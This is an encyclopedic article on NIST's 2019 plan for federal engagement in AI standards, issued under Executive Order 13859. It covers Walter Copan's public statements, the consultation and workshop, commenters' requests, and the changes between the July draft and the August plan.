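# Walter Copan and NIST's 2019 plan for federal engagement in AI standards

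## What the executive order asked of NIST

On 11 February 2019, President Donald Trump signed *Executive Order 13859*, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". One subsection gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and research laboratory within the US Department of Commerce, 180 days to produce a plan for how federal agencies should take part in making technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). Walter Copan, NIST's director in 2019, was the public spokesman for the work.

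The 180-day deadline fell on 10 August 2019, as the law firm Wiley Rein noted in its alert *NIST Requests Information on AI Standards* (2019). NIST consulted the public in May, released a draft in July and submitted the final plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), on 9 August. Trump had asked for a plan of engagement, so NIST did not have to write any AI standards itself. In the United States, private organisations write most standards, and federal agencies may join their committees.

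### Technical standards and their legal force

The standards in the 2019 plan are documents, not the national measurement standards that NIST also maintains. NIST took its definition from a 2004 guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide defines a standard as a document containing rules, guidelines or characteristics for "common and repeated use", which the participants have settled by consensus and a recognised body has approved.

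Such a document may define terms or specify a product's size or performance, a test method, a data format or the wording of a label. The White House Office of Management and Budget sets federal policy on standards in *OMB Circular A-119* (2016), which gives instructions to agencies. The circular's definition of a standard excludes professional standards of personal conduct and institutional codes of ethics. It would therefore exclude a company's published code of AI ethics, but it could include an agreed method for measuring how often a face recognition system picks the wrong person.

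Toy safety shows how a voluntary standard can acquire legal force. ASTM International, a private standards body, publishes a toy safety standard called F963. Congress made it mandatory for children's toys in 2008, as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates them, explains in *Toy Safety*. ASTM still writes the text, and the commission's regulation identifies which edition applies. Inez Tenenbaum (2016), a former chair of the commission, wrote that its staff take part in a number of ASTM's technical committees.

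A purchase contract can have the same effect on a smaller scale. If an agency writes a standard into a contract, the supplier has to meet it, but other firms can ignore it. The Office of Management and Budget counts both routes as "use" of a standard, whether the agency copies the text or cites it. Federal regulations contain about 6,000 references to private-sector standards, according to *U.S. Standards System*, an undated page on the reference site StandardsPortal. Engineers who draft a voluntary standard may therefore be drafting a future legal requirement, so a government has good reason to care who sits on the committee.

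One drawback of citation is that a rule naming one edition of a standard keeps that edition in force even after the standards body updates the standard. The budget office asks agencies to review such references only every three to five years, unless something urgent comes up.

### Private standards bodies and federal agencies

According to NIST's plan, the private sector develops most voluntary consensus standards in the United States. Agencies tell standards committees what the government needs, lend them technical experts, and later cite the resulting standards in rules and purchases. The Office of Management and Budget supports this arrangement because the government avoids the cost of developing its own standards, pays less for goods and can draw on industry expertise.

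NIST wrote that some other governments, which it did not name, manage standards work centrally and use it to support domestic industrial policy, sometimes harming open competition. In privately run standards work, fees and working methods can make it hard for small firms, public interest groups and ordinary citizens to take part. The Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider such barriers when they evaluate a standard.

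The circular also sets conditions for calling a standards body a "voluntary consensus" body. Interested parties must be able to join without discrimination, no single interest may dominate, the procedures must be public and fair, and there must be a way to appeal. Consensus means general agreement and does not require unanimity. If a standard includes patented technology, the body's rules must also provide for licences on reasonable or royalty-free terms.

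Congress wrote the government's preference for such standards into the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which became law in March 1996. Section 12(d) requires agencies to carry out their policies using standards from voluntary consensus bodies, and to consult those bodies. Agencies must also help develop the standards when this serves the public interest and fits their missions, authorities, priorities and budgets. An agency may use other standards if compliance would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send the budget office an explanation. NIST (2023) reported that the Department of Commerce has summarised these exceptions for the budget office every year since 1997.

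These rules leave agencies a good deal of freedom. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) defines "impractical" broadly enough to cover a standard that is inefficient or less useful than another one, and regulators keep their full statutory power to decide how much risk the public should bear. The condition on budgets matters more for a plan about engagement, because an agency without the money or staff to send someone to a committee has a lawful reason to stay away, even though OMB urges agencies in the circular to give the work adequate priority in their budgets.

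Officials who attend participate as equals with other members. They may argue, vote and chair committees if their agency allows it, but they should avoid even the appearance of undue influence. Their presence does not commit their agency to the result.

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to base product regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose. The agreement covers goods, but not services or government purchasing. Within those limits, an international standard can shape American regulation even if American officials did not help write it.

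### The order's provisions on AI standards

Trump's order launched the American AI Initiative, with five principles and six objectives that covered standards as well as research funding, data, education and the protection of American technology from rivals. In section 1(b), the administration linked standards to economic growth, stating that the United States must drive the development of "appropriate technical standards" so that new AI industries can form and existing industries can adopt the technology.

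Section 1(d), which does not mention standards, commits the country to "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies" and to protect "civil liberties, privacy, and American values" in their use. The stated purpose is to realise the full potential of AI for the American people, so trust is presented partly as a condition of wide adoption.

The order makes that connection in section 2(d), one of its objectives for the agencies that carry it out. They must "ensure" that technical standards leave AI systems as little exposed as possible to malicious attacks and match the government's priorities, namely innovation and the public's trust and confidence in AI. They must also develop international standards to promote and protect those priorities. "Ensure" is a strong verb here, because an agency's delegate is one of many participants in a committee that no single interest is supposed to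 dominate. NIST replaced the words about attacks with an ellipsis when it quoted this objective in its plan, although it listed security and resiliency among the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

The assignment itself is in section 6(d). It directs the secretary of commerce, through the director of NIST, to issue a plan for federal engagement in developing standards and related tools that support "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". The plan had to contain:

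- the federal government's priority needs for standardisation in the development and deployment of AI systems;
- the standards bodies in which agencies should seek membership, with the aim of establishing or supporting American technical leadership;
- the opportunities for, and challenges to, US leadership in AI standardisation.

All of this had to be consistent with OMB Circular A-119, so NIST had to work within the existing system and could not, for instance, make government-written AI standards the normal choice. The item on membership is in slight tension with the circular, because agencies were to join standards bodies to secure American leadership, while under the circular their representatives are supposed to behave as equals and avoid undue influence. The two are compatible if leadership comes from better technical work or from members electing an American chair, and the order's phrase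 "technical leadership roles" allows that reading.

NIST was to lead the drafting of the plan, with help from whichever agencies the secretary of commerce thought relevant. It was also to consult companies, universities, non-governmental organisations and others "as appropriate", and a White House committee on AI "as needed".

The neighbouring paragraphs, under the heading "Guidance for Regulation of AI Applications", gave the Office of Management and Budget a heavier task with the same 180-day deadline. Its director had to publish a draft for comment and then issue a memorandum to all agencies on regulatory and non-regulatory approaches to AI. Agencies with regulatory powers that were carrying out the order then had another 180 days to submit plans for becoming consistent with the memorandum. Section 6(d) did not require any agency to adopt the recommendations in NIST's plan or report on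 them. It also did not require a public draft of the plan, though NIST published one.

The order did not supply money either. Section 10 makes the order subject to the availability of appropriations and rules out any right that a private party could enforce in court. A company or campaign group therefore could not sue under the order because it disliked the plan or because agencies ignored it.

The order also leaves its central terms unclear. Section 9 defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", including research, prototypes, data sets and standards. This describes a category of spending and doesn't help determine which systems a standard should cover. The section does not define "trustworthy". NIST had to supply its own working description of AI, which covers software and hardware that can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions, or do tasks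 that require human-like abilities such as sight, speech, planning or physical movement.

### NIST's powers and its director

NIST dates from 1901 and describes itself as a non-regulatory federal agency. Under the section of the U.S. Code on its *Establishment, functions, and activities* (2017), it helps industry with measurement and technology, advises government on technical problems, coordinates agencies' use of private-sector standards, and cooperates with other organisations in establishing voluntary standards. None of these functions lets NIST compel a company or another agency to adopt a standard. For NIST's work on cyber risks to critical infrastructure, Congress expressly barred the director from requiring particular products or designs.

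Since January 2017 the law has authorised the secretary of commerce, acting through the director, to serve as the president's principal adviser on standards policy that bears on technological competitiveness and innovation. Both the statute and section 6(d) of the order place the secretary first, although the think tank CSIS, in its biography *Walter G. Copan*, gives the adviser's title to Copan himself. The director is also under secretary of commerce for standards and technology. Under a neighbouring part of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the under secretary with the Senate's consent, and the director reports to the secretary and has general supervision of the institute.

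Copan held both posts from October 2017 to January 2021. He is a physical chemist with a doctorate from Case Western Reserve University, and he spent much of his career in technology transfer, moving research from laboratories into commercial use. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's biography, *Dr. Walter Copan*, he ran licensing at the chemicals company Lubrizol and later worked on commercialisation at two Department of Energy laboratories, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory and Brookhaven.

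Copan told Mitch Ambrose of the American Institute of Physics in September 2017, just after his nomination, that his earlier dealings with NIST had been "more periodic than constant". In the interview, published as *NIST Director Nominee Discusses His Vision for the Agency* (Ambrose, 2017), he admired the institute's "convening power", meaning its ability to bring together industry, universities, federal agencies and nonprofits. He called the directorship a science role with no politics in it, though in the same answer he described NIST as "truly America first", echoing the president's slogan. His priorities included technology transfer, the biological sciences and cybersecurity, but AI did not come up in the interview.

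## May 2019: the public consultation and Copan's case for standards

NIST opened its consultation on 1 May 2019, 79 days after Trump signed the order. It had 101 of its 180 days left to hear from the public, write a draft, take comments on it and finish the plan. NIST published the request for information, *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of notices. Kevin Kimball, the institute's chief of staff, signed it, and Elham Tabassi of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory took questions.

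NIST first gave the public until 31 May to comment. Several interested parties asked for more time, and in a second notice, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), NIST moved the deadline to 10 June. This extended the consultation from 30 days to 40 and left less time for drafting. On 4 June, Chuck Romine, also of the laboratory, presented the remaining schedule in *NIST AI Activities* (Romine, 2019). Federal agencies would get the draft on 19 June and the public would get it on 1 July. The final text would go for clearance on 30 July.

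| Date in 2019 | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February | 0 | Trump signs the order |
| 1 May | 79 | NIST publishes the request for information |
| 24 May | 102 | NIST dates its draft outline |
| 30 May | 108 | Workshop |
| 31 May | 109 | Original deadline for replies |
| 10 June | 119 | Extended deadline |
| 2 July | 141 | NIST publishes the draft plan |
| 10 August | 180 | Final plan due |

Staff therefore had nine days between the close of the consultation and the planned agency review. About two-thirds of the 97 entries in NIST's log, *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), are dated after the original deadline of 31 May. Of these, 40 are dated 10 June and 25 have other dates.

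NIST had sketched the plan's structure before most of the replies arrived. The *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019) is dated 24 May, six days before the workshop and 17 days before the consultation closed, and only seven entries in the log are that early. The outline has five parts, from the assignment to recommendations for the government and for the "AI community". Its headings are broad enough to hold almost any content, so the early date doesn't show that staff had already reached their conclusions. At least one reply went almost directly into the July draft. A commenter from the Department of Homeland Security traced a text box headed "Wanted: Nimble, Multi-Channel Standards Development" to the submission from the engineers' organisation IEEE.

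### The 18 questions

NIST set out 18 topics in three groups. Topics 1 to 8 covered existing and upcoming standards and tools, topics 9 to 12 covered American leadership, and topics 13 to 18 covered what federal agencies should do first. Respondents could skip topics or raise others.

Topic 8 was the closest to the order's language about reliable and trustworthy systems. NIST asked which standards and guidance would advance the "trustworthy aspects" of AI, and gave accuracy, transparency, security, privacy and robustness as examples. In Topic 15, NIST asked whether agencies should prioritize standards that apply across the whole economy or standards for a single sector or use.

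NIST asked in topic 16 whether the government's existing approach, with its emphasis on private-sector leadership, was adequate. The question was more open than the order required. Circular A-119 bound NIST, so a respondent who answered "no" was asking for a policy change that NIST could not make on its own.

The consultation's scope was wide. NIST's examples of AI ranged from voicemail transcription to unmanned aircraft, and its list of "related tools" included test code, reference data sets and training programmes. NIST also let respondents define "standards" as they wished, provided that they explained what they meant. OpenAI used the word to mean reference data and agreed techniques for assessing what an AI system can do. The privacy group EPIC (2019) urged NIST to begin implementing the OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence, which it called the first international standard for AI.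 Those principles are a set of policy commitments that the United States had recently endorsed. Because the definitions varied so much, a count of respondents for or against "AI standards" would mean very little.

### Who replied, and what they asked for

Romine reported at least 34 replies on 4 June. The final log has 97 entries, including one marked late, but fewer separate respondents because it includes several repeats (the Software & Information Industry Association appears three times). Companies and trade associations account for about half. Respondents included Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Nvidia, Bank of America, the American Medical Association and the World Institute on Disability.

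One response could also represent many organisations. The American National Standards Institute, which coordinates private standards work in the United States, asked its members to send their views by 20 May and then responded on their behalf, as ANSI (2019) announced. NIST logged that response on 6 June, which would have been too late under the original deadline.

Respondents differed over how active the government should be. ITI (2019), a trade association for technology companies, wrote that leadership in innovation comes from industry. It wanted the government to support and participate in standards work, partly because agencies would be major customers for the results.

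IEEE-USA (2019), which represents about 200,000 engineers and other professionals, went further. It argued that the federal government should help guide the American standards system and make sure it meets the public's needs, because no single organisation controls it. It asked agencies to assign qualified staff to standards work and to buy products that comply with standards where possible. It also wanted civil rights groups to help develop standards for the AI that judges and police use. It suggested standards for the people who operate AI systems where life, liberty or health is at stake, such as hospital staff who interpret a diagnostic program's output. IEEE-USA had its own interest in the matter, since IEEE runs a large standards body, and the reply lists 17 of that body's AI projects.

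The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a Washington think tank, was more worried about premature regulation. It argued that policymakers were paying too much attention to oversight and too little to the technical standards that oversight depends on. It gave the example of a law requiring decisions to be transparent. Without an agreed definition of algorithmic transparency and a way to measure it, nobody can easily tell whether a system complies, and buyers hesitate. The think tank wanted NIST to turn the discussion back to technical standards. It also warned that China might use its growing role in international standards bodies to disadvantage foreign firms, citing China's 2003 rule that wireless devices support an encryption standard incompatible with those used elsewhere.

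Putting technical standards first depends on somebody wanting to write them. A joint reply from the Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019), with two Cambridge researchers, argued that companies develop standards when customers ask for them, or when compliance improves their reputation or protects them from lawsuits. Few customers ask for research on the safety of future, more capable systems, so market demand understates the need for it. The group asked for federal research money and a national AI testbed at NIST. It also wanted the plan to indicate that standards would become conditions in government contracts, which would give companies a commercial reason to help write them.

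The same group nevertheless called existing federal policy adequate. It supported private leadership and preferred standards that specify performance over those that prescribe a design. But it warned that standards can keep small firms out of a market and can become an informal shield against liability for companies that comply.

OpenAI (2019) also asked for a testbed and described it in more detail. Its "AI Safety Testbed" would have a computing cluster for assessing systems, a small robotics facility and a suite of software tests open to everyone. As an example, OpenAI described a set of hazardous virtual worlds from its unpublished research, in which a simulated agent has to complete a task without causing damage. A factory might one day require an agent to pass a standard set of such worlds before deploying it. OpenAI acknowledged that developers did not yet agree enough on what would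 count as assurance of safety. It also suspected that many safety techniques would have to be applied during a system's development, which a test of the finished product would miss.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI, at the University of California, Berkeley, had a more basic objection. Nearly all AI benchmarks reward a system for achieving a fixed objective as well as possible. People can't state their objectives completely, the centre argued, so a system can score well and still do harm. It gave the example of social media programs that learned to maximise clicks. Its research uses a model in which the machine starts out uncertain about what the human wants and therefore defers, for instance by letting the human switch it off.

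The Berkeley centre proposed that developers publicly describe their systems' possible side effects. Companies whose AI software reaches enough Americans would also have to pay an outside auditor to study its effects on users over periods ranging, for example, from one month to ten years. These proposals go well beyond a voluntary standard. NIST could help develop methods for such audits, but only Congress or a regulator could make companies commission them.

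The Center for Democracy & Technology (2019), a civil liberties group, made requests that were easier for NIST to meet. It wanted common formats for "datasheets", which record a data set's origin and known biases, and "model cards", which describe a model's capabilities and limits, so that agencies could compare vendors' claims consistently. The group also objected to restricted access to standards, because overseers and members of the public need to read a standard to judge whether a system meets it. It thought NIST could run open processes that included a wider range of interests than industry-led work would.

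### The workshop of 30 May

NIST held its workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, while replies were still arriving. The event's page, *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards Workshop* (2019), lists an annotated outline of the plan as the expected outcome, so participants were there partly to mark up the document of 24 May. Romine's slides show a morning panel on the future of AI standards and an afternoon panel on federal agencies' needs. There were also six breakout sessions.

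Romine counted 217 attendees, and NIST later reported more than 200 participants. Another count was about 215 people in person and 210 online. The figures agree closely if Romine left out the online audience, which would put the total at around 425.

The fullest account of the discussion is *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), written by a participant from the National Information Standards Organization (NISO). The morning panel had speakers from Microsoft and Nvidia, along with Lynne Parker of the White House science office and Joshua New. The NISO participant grouped New with the government side, but New worked for the Center for Data Innovation and had co-signed its reply to NIST. All the speakers wanted a balance between standards and innovation.

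McDaniel (2019) reports in *Feds, Industry Detail How US Should Work on Global Standards for AI* that Parker also said American companies had dominated standards discussions because most of the inventions were theirs. She did not think the country could assume that this would keep working in its favour.

NIST gave the morning panel and the breakout groups a model that divides the use of AI into six stages:

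1. data collection and processing
2. the model
3. verification and validation
4. deployment
5. operation and monitoring
6. the decision or prediction

The question was whether the model helped to show where different kinds of standards might fit. For example, a rule for recording where data came from belongs at the first stage. A limit on wrongful loan refusals concerns the last, and a system could meet the first standard but fail this one. NISO used the six stages again in its written reply to NIST to show where its expertise in data and metadata could help.

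According to NISO, the breakout groups came closest to agreement on ethics. Participants wanted government agencies to develop ethical standards and tie them to technical ones, so that technical details would not undermine ethical aims. That proposal is hard to reconcile with Circular A-119, which excludes ethics codes and favors private standards bodies. Jason Matusow, who ran Microsoft's standards group, wanted trained ethicists in the discussion but doubted that any "magical standard" could define ethics.

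Human oversight was more contentious. Software might check compliance with some technical standards by itself, such as a required data format. Participants thought people would have to supervise standards about outcomes and correct them as AI systems became more complex. They also debated whether to license people, or even algorithms, to judge fairness. All this comes from one participant, and there were six breakout sessions, so the agreement on ethics may not have extended beyond the groups this person joined.

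### Copan's argument

Copan made the public case for the plan, which his staff wrote. Kimball signed both notices, and the final plan lists Tabassi, Carnahan, Hogan and Heyman as its authors. Three of Copan's four statements between May and August are quoted in NIST press releases, and the fourth comes from press coverage of the workshop.

Copan made his full argument on 1 May, in the release announcing the request (NIST, 2019). He said that technical standards, performance metrics and tools would "foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies". Trust would lead the market to adopt new inventions, and these inventions would contribute to the country's economic and national security. His reasoning follows the order closely, but he put more weight on measurement, NIST's speciality, and said that robust standards would help people understand and validate a fast-changing technology.

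For the first step, from standards to trust, he cited NIST's long history of making technologies more secure, usable and reliable. He gave no specific case, but IEEE-USA's reply contains a good one. Since 1992 NIST had sponsored the Text Retrieval Conference, which runs yearly tests of software for searching large collections of documents. According to IEEE-USA, results from its legal track gave courts the data they needed to approve AI tools for finding evidence in lawsuits. Here measurement did lead to confidence and then to use, although the confidence was that of judges assessing a narrow task, not of the general public.

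The Berkeley centre's objection applies to this step too. Passing a test justifies trust in a system only if the test measures what matters to the people affected. A poorly chosen test may lead people to trust a system without good reason. Copan didn't address this possibility in his statements.

He gave no evidence for the second step, from trust to adoption. The Center for Data Innovation's point about buyers who can't compare systems supports it, at least for hospitals, agencies and other careful purchasers. But in consumer technology, wide adoption evidently didn't have to wait for standards. The Berkeley centre noted that companies had already deployed AI applications affecting billions of people without any process for auditing the decisions behind them. Copan also took the last step, from adoption to economic and national security, as given, as did the order.

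On 30 May, Copan began with public unease about AI. Edwards (2019), in *NIST Holds Workshop for AI Standards Development Effort; Walter Copan Quoted*, reported him as saying that "we're living in an environment where there's concern", which made standards and tools an important initiative. He wanted to make the most of AI "while ensuring safety, privacy and security". In the release on the draft plan of 2 July, NIST quoted him in almost the same words about AI's promise and the same three concerns. He added that the federal government had an important part to play, with industry and academia, in keeping the United States ahead.

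NIST announced the final plan on 12 August in *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development* (2019). By then, Copan was talking mainly about method. He said the government could help by working with experts, investing in research and engaging with the international standards community, and that it should support standards that were "flexible and inclusive" and suited to rapid change. He did not mention public trust or any particular risk in this statement.

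Copan did not mention bias or discrimination, lost jobs, decisions that nobody can explain, or the dangers of more capable systems in any of the four statements. He mentioned privacy but not the wider civil liberties that appear in the order. A few sentences in a press release leave little room for detail, and his staff covered more topics. NIST asked about transparency and robustness in its request, and Romine's June slides described work on explainable AI as a basis for addressing fairness and bias.

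## The July draft and the August plan

NIST took comments on its draft from 2 to 19 July 2019 and submitted the final plan three weeks later. The two texts have the same structure and share most of their wording. In the final plan, NIST revised its list of trustworthy properties, softened two calls for federal leadership and added an explanation of why it would not tell agencies which standards bodies to join.

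### Nine areas of standards

NIST divided AI standards into nine areas: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interaction, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. A table shows whether each area has standards available, in development, or both. Eight areas have both, but trustworthiness has only standards in development, so NIST knew of no approved standard in the area closest to the order's wording.

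NIST used the label "available" wherever a standards body had approved something relevant, often for another technology, so the label does not mean that standards written for AI existed. NIST's example for networking is an IEEE guide to wireless communication in vehicles, and its example for risk management is a general standard on information security. In a comment on the draft, Daniel Clouse (2019) worried that the label would make further work look like a low priority. The final plan keeps the label and includes a note explaining it, though no document shows that NIST added the note in response to his comment.

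NIST also judged terminology, data, human interaction, metrics, networking and performance testing to be the most suitable areas for immediate work. It considered safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness, such as explainability and security, to be in their "formative stages" and in need of research first. Safety has an "available" mark even though NIST considered it one of the least ready areas.

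NIST wanted both horizontal standards in these areas, which apply across sectors, and vertical ones, which serve one sector. Jamie Ferguson (2019) of the health care provider Kaiser Permanente asked for a fuller explanation of the distinction and gave health care as an example of a sector with its own needs.

### Levels of engagement and steps for an agency

NIST described four levels at which an agency could engage with a standards project:

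- Monitoring: staff follow the work of a project or a standards body.
- Participating: they comment on important standards and contribute to them, or observe a committee.
- Influencing: they build relationships with the main participants and offer expertise in formal and informal discussions.
- Leading: they convene the group, edit the standard, act as liaison between groups or serve on a standards body's board.

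Every level requires qualified employees or contractors. NIST gave no rule for matching a level to a project, so each agency has to decide for itself.

The trade association ITI defined leadership differently in its *Response to Draft “Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards and Related Tools”* (2019). It argued that the number of participants, submissions or official posts is a poor measure of leadership. In ITI's view, a leader wins consensus, ensures quality and gets people to adopt the standard.

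NIST also set out five steps for an agency. The illustration below applies them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), because NIST described it as "ahead of the curve" for proposing a framework for medical software that keeps learning from use. NIST did not work through a case, and the illustration is not an account of what the FDA did.

1. Identify how AI can further the agency's mission. The FDA regulates medical devices, so it might start with a program that looks for tumours on scans.
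2. Know the relevant laws, policies and resources. Staff would read Circular A-119 and could turn to the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy.
3. Survey existing standards and tools, and find the gaps. NIST's appendix lists an IEEE project on the quality of medical data sets and another on terminology for evaluating AI medical devices. Suppose that staff find no agreed method for retesting a program after it has learned from new patients.
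4. Use appropriate standards if they exist. A general information security standard might cover the way the program stores patient records.
5. Help develop standards if none exist or if existing ones fall short. The FDA would look for agencies with the same need, perhaps the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals. It would then choose a committee and a level of engagement, and train someone to take part. It might lead a project on retesting and only monitor the one on terminology.

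An agency can complete the first four steps mostly by reading and consulting, but the last requires committee work, which takes up an expert's time for months or years.

### Four recommendations and their lead agencies

In the last part of the plan, NIST made four recommendations to the government as a whole and suggested lead agencies for some of the actions under them.

| Recommendation | Examples of actions | Suggested leads |
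|---|---|---|
| Strengthen knowledge, leadership and coordination among agencies | Appoint a Standards Coordinator; train staff | Office of Management and Budget for compliance with federal policy; Department of Commerce and Office of Personnel Management for staff |
| Promote research on trustworthiness | Develop metrics and data sets; study risk management | Department of Commerce, National Science Foundation and other research funders |
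| Expand public-private partnerships | Join committees early; encourage benchmarking | Department of Commerce for benchmarking; National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce for research on ethics and standards |
| Engage internationally | Exchange information with like-minded countries; track foreign strategies | Departments of Commerce, State and Justice |

NIST leads the Department of Commerce's share of this work. A White House subcommittee on machine learning and AI would appoint the Standards Coordinator, who would collect agencies' needs and plans and assess whether current standards work meets them. NIST did not propose giving the coordinator any power over agencies.

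The four recommendations contain 18 actions. NIST suggested leads for ten of them and assigned another, appointing the coordinator, to the subcommittee. It left the other seven to all agencies with an interest in AI, which should "consider" contributing. One of those seven, increasing participation in standards committees, is the action closest to the order's purpose.

None of the actions has a deadline or a budget. NIST's later summary page, *Plan for Federal AI Standards Engagement*, says the government "will commit" to deeper and longer engagement. The wording in the plan itself is "should commit", which is more accurate because NIST could not commit other agencies to anything.

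### The argument about timing

In both versions, NIST warned that standards can come too early or too late. A committee that starts too soon may not understand the technology well enough, so its standard doesn't fit the purpose and hinders innovation. If it waits too long, companies have built their infrastructure around existing products, and the dominant firms have the market power to resist change. A better standard may then not be accepted, which also hinders innovation.

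NIST gave no example, but explainability can serve as a hypothetical one. If a committee had settled in 2019 on one method of explaining a program's decisions, buyers might have kept demanding it after researchers found a better one. If the committee had waited ten years, each large vendor might have had its own method and little reason to give it up.

NIST's remedies were to review standards regularly and do more research in the areas that were not ready. It also urged agencies to join committees early, when members decide a standard's scope and who will lead the work. This is compatible with the warning about premature standards, because a committee can start meeting well before it publishes a standard. But NIST did not say how an agency could recognise the right time to publish.

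To reduce the risk of starting early, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2019), a research group at Georgetown University, recommended standards that specify a result and leave the method open, since these can stay valid as the technology changes. NIST already listed a preference for such standards elsewhere in the draft, but it did not add the point to its discussion of timing. Microsoft (2019) similarly warned that standardised metrics cannot keep up with fast innovation once a committee has fixed them.

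CSET's other comments suggest that, for safety, delay is the greater danger. CSET argued that pressure to bring products to market quickly, together with weak technical foundations, might lead companies to give safety standards low priority. As evidence, it cited MLPerf, an industry benchmarking project, and said such early private efforts focused mostly on interoperability and training performance, with less attention to safety and security. One project is weak evidence for a claim about a whole industry, but the incentive CSET described is plausible.

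### What commenters asked for

NIST reported comments from more than 40 organisations. The log, NIST's *Public Comments* (2019), has 43 entries, including a few from individuals and several from federal agencies. Commenters sent 28 of the 43 on the last day, 19 July. Under the schedule Romine presented in June, staff then had 11 days to revise the text before it went for clearance.

A post on the online forum LessWrong, *NIST draft plan for AI standards development*, urged readers to send comments about safety. It called the draft an early phase of "the regulatory process", which overstates the plan's role because the plan bound no company or agency. CSET and the Center for the Governance of AI (2019) both commented on safety, the latter again writing with its partners from the earlier consultation, but no evidence connects their comments to the post.

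NIST's comment form required specific replacement text, so readers can trace some changes by their wording. The Center for the Governance of AI proposed a sentence saying standards should help AI systems work in a "robust, secure and safe way" throughout their life cycles. The final plan includes that sentence word for word as an area of some consensus. The center noted that the idea came from the OECD's AI principles and that other groups had made the same point, so it may not deserve sole credit.

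Microsoft wrote that specialists trained in law and ethics, rather than engineers on standards committees, should deal with legal, ethical and societal questions. NIST added a sentence saying this in nearly the same words. It also included most of Microsoft's statement that existing standards for governing information technology apply equally to AI.

ITI wanted agencies to adapt existing standards before developing competing ones. In the draft, the fifth step applied only if no appropriate standard existed. In the final plan, it also applies if existing standards "do not fully meet agency requirements", a phrase almost identical to ITI's. IBM (2019) asked that new privacy standards build on the NIST Privacy Framework, and a footnote in the final plan now calls for consistency with it.

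Philip Ashlock of the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, wrote in the agency's comments that NIST had described general principles without naming "specific horizontal or vertical areas for prioritization". NIST put this phrase into the final plan, listing it among the subjects on which the Standards Coordinator should collect and share information. NIST thus accepted that somebody should set priorities but left the task for later.

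NIST did not take up several of the larger requests. CSET had proposed a National AI Testbed, where researchers could share sensitive data and tools securely. In addition to the coordinator, ITI wanted a coordination board with members from all relevant agencies. SIIA (2019), the software industry's trade association, wanted NIST to prioritize tools for auditing systems that make important decisions about people, such as credit scoring and recruitment. The final plan supports testbeds and auditing tools only in general terms.

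### Changes between the two texts

| Subject | July draft | August plan |
|---|---|---|
| Properties found only in one version's main list of trustworthy characteristics | Privacy, robustness | Resiliency, objectivity, accountability |
| Open-source and other non-traditional standards work | "Lead" | "Advance" |
| Benchmarking | "Lead in" | "Spur" |
| Label for ethics, governance and privacy standards | "Additional AI-related standards" | "Non-technical standards" |
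| Who decides which risks to accept | System owners | System owners and users, "within existing regulations and policies" |
| Federal standards staff | Skills and training | Skills, training and a career path |

The main lists of trustworthy properties in the draft and the plan both include accuracy, reliability, security, explainability and safety. The differences between the lists are smaller than they look. NIST had already included resiliency in a footnote to the draft. The plan treats robustness as separate from trustworthiness, instead of as part of it, because NIST replaced "trustworthy AI" in many places with the order's fuller phrase, "reliable, robust, and trustworthy". Accountability is in the plan's main list but not in its other lists of trustworthy properties.

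NIST did not define objectivity. Wiley Rein thought the word appeared to cover bias. The Center for the Governance of AI had asked NIST to add fairness and accountability, and a GSA commenter, Ryan Day, suggested treating fairness as a separate subject. NIST added accountability but not fairness, and no document shows whether it added accountability because of the center's request.

NIST also removed privacy from the draft's list of aspects of trustworthiness for which agencies and companies needed metrics. It still wanted privacy considerations in any standard on handling personal data, but the final plan covers privacy mainly through the standards that NIST now called "non-technical". That label fits poorly, because one of NIST's examples is an international standard on the architecture of systems that protect privacy.

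Organizations disagreed about how far engineers can settle ethical questions. Microsoft warned that engineering standards could "over-reach" into questions on which countries and social groups differ. The Center for the Governance of AI asked NIST to state that such work was already under way, next to its remark that the scientific basis might be insufficient. Industry was divided, since ITI wanted the government to commit to work on AI ethics. NIST continued to express doubt about the scientific basis and added that technical standards cannot address every ethical issue.

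The draft let system owners decide which risks to accept, mitigate or avoid. The Center for the Governance of AI wanted NIST to delete that sentence because owners can impose risks on other people. It gave the example of autonomous vehicle makers, who already have to follow regulations and standards. Gwynne Kostin of the GSA called the passage an important caveat because government offices tend to choose the most stringent option. NIST kept the sentence but revised it to let both owners and users decide, within existing rules. The revision still gave no say to people such as pedestrians, who neither own nor use the car, and existing rules protect them only from risks that regulators have already addressed.

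Microsoft had also objected to the word "lead" for open-source work because it thought industry should lead most such projects. It suggested "lead or participate in", but NIST chose "advance", so the documents don't establish that Microsoft caused the change. In practice, the government kept a leading role in benchmarking. Although "spur" also sounds weaker than "lead in", NIST named the Department of Commerce as the suggested lead in the same item, which the draft had not done.

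The career path was the most concrete addition. NIST recommended that promotion prospects reward expertise and participation in standards work, so that serving on committees would not hold back an official's career. GSA staff had asked for incentives to take part. One of them, Joshua Fuehrer, proposed spending $100 million on recruitment and retraining, but NIST did not include a sum.

The draft called for giving everyone who wanted one a "seat at the table", "regardless of resources". In another small cut, NIST removed the last three words, though it added a call for "balanced" communities of participants. The deleted words had addressed the cost of committee work, an obstacle to the inclusiveness that Copan praised in August.

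### The plan and the terms of the order

NIST submitted the plan one day before the deadline. Its contents match the order's three requirements less neatly.

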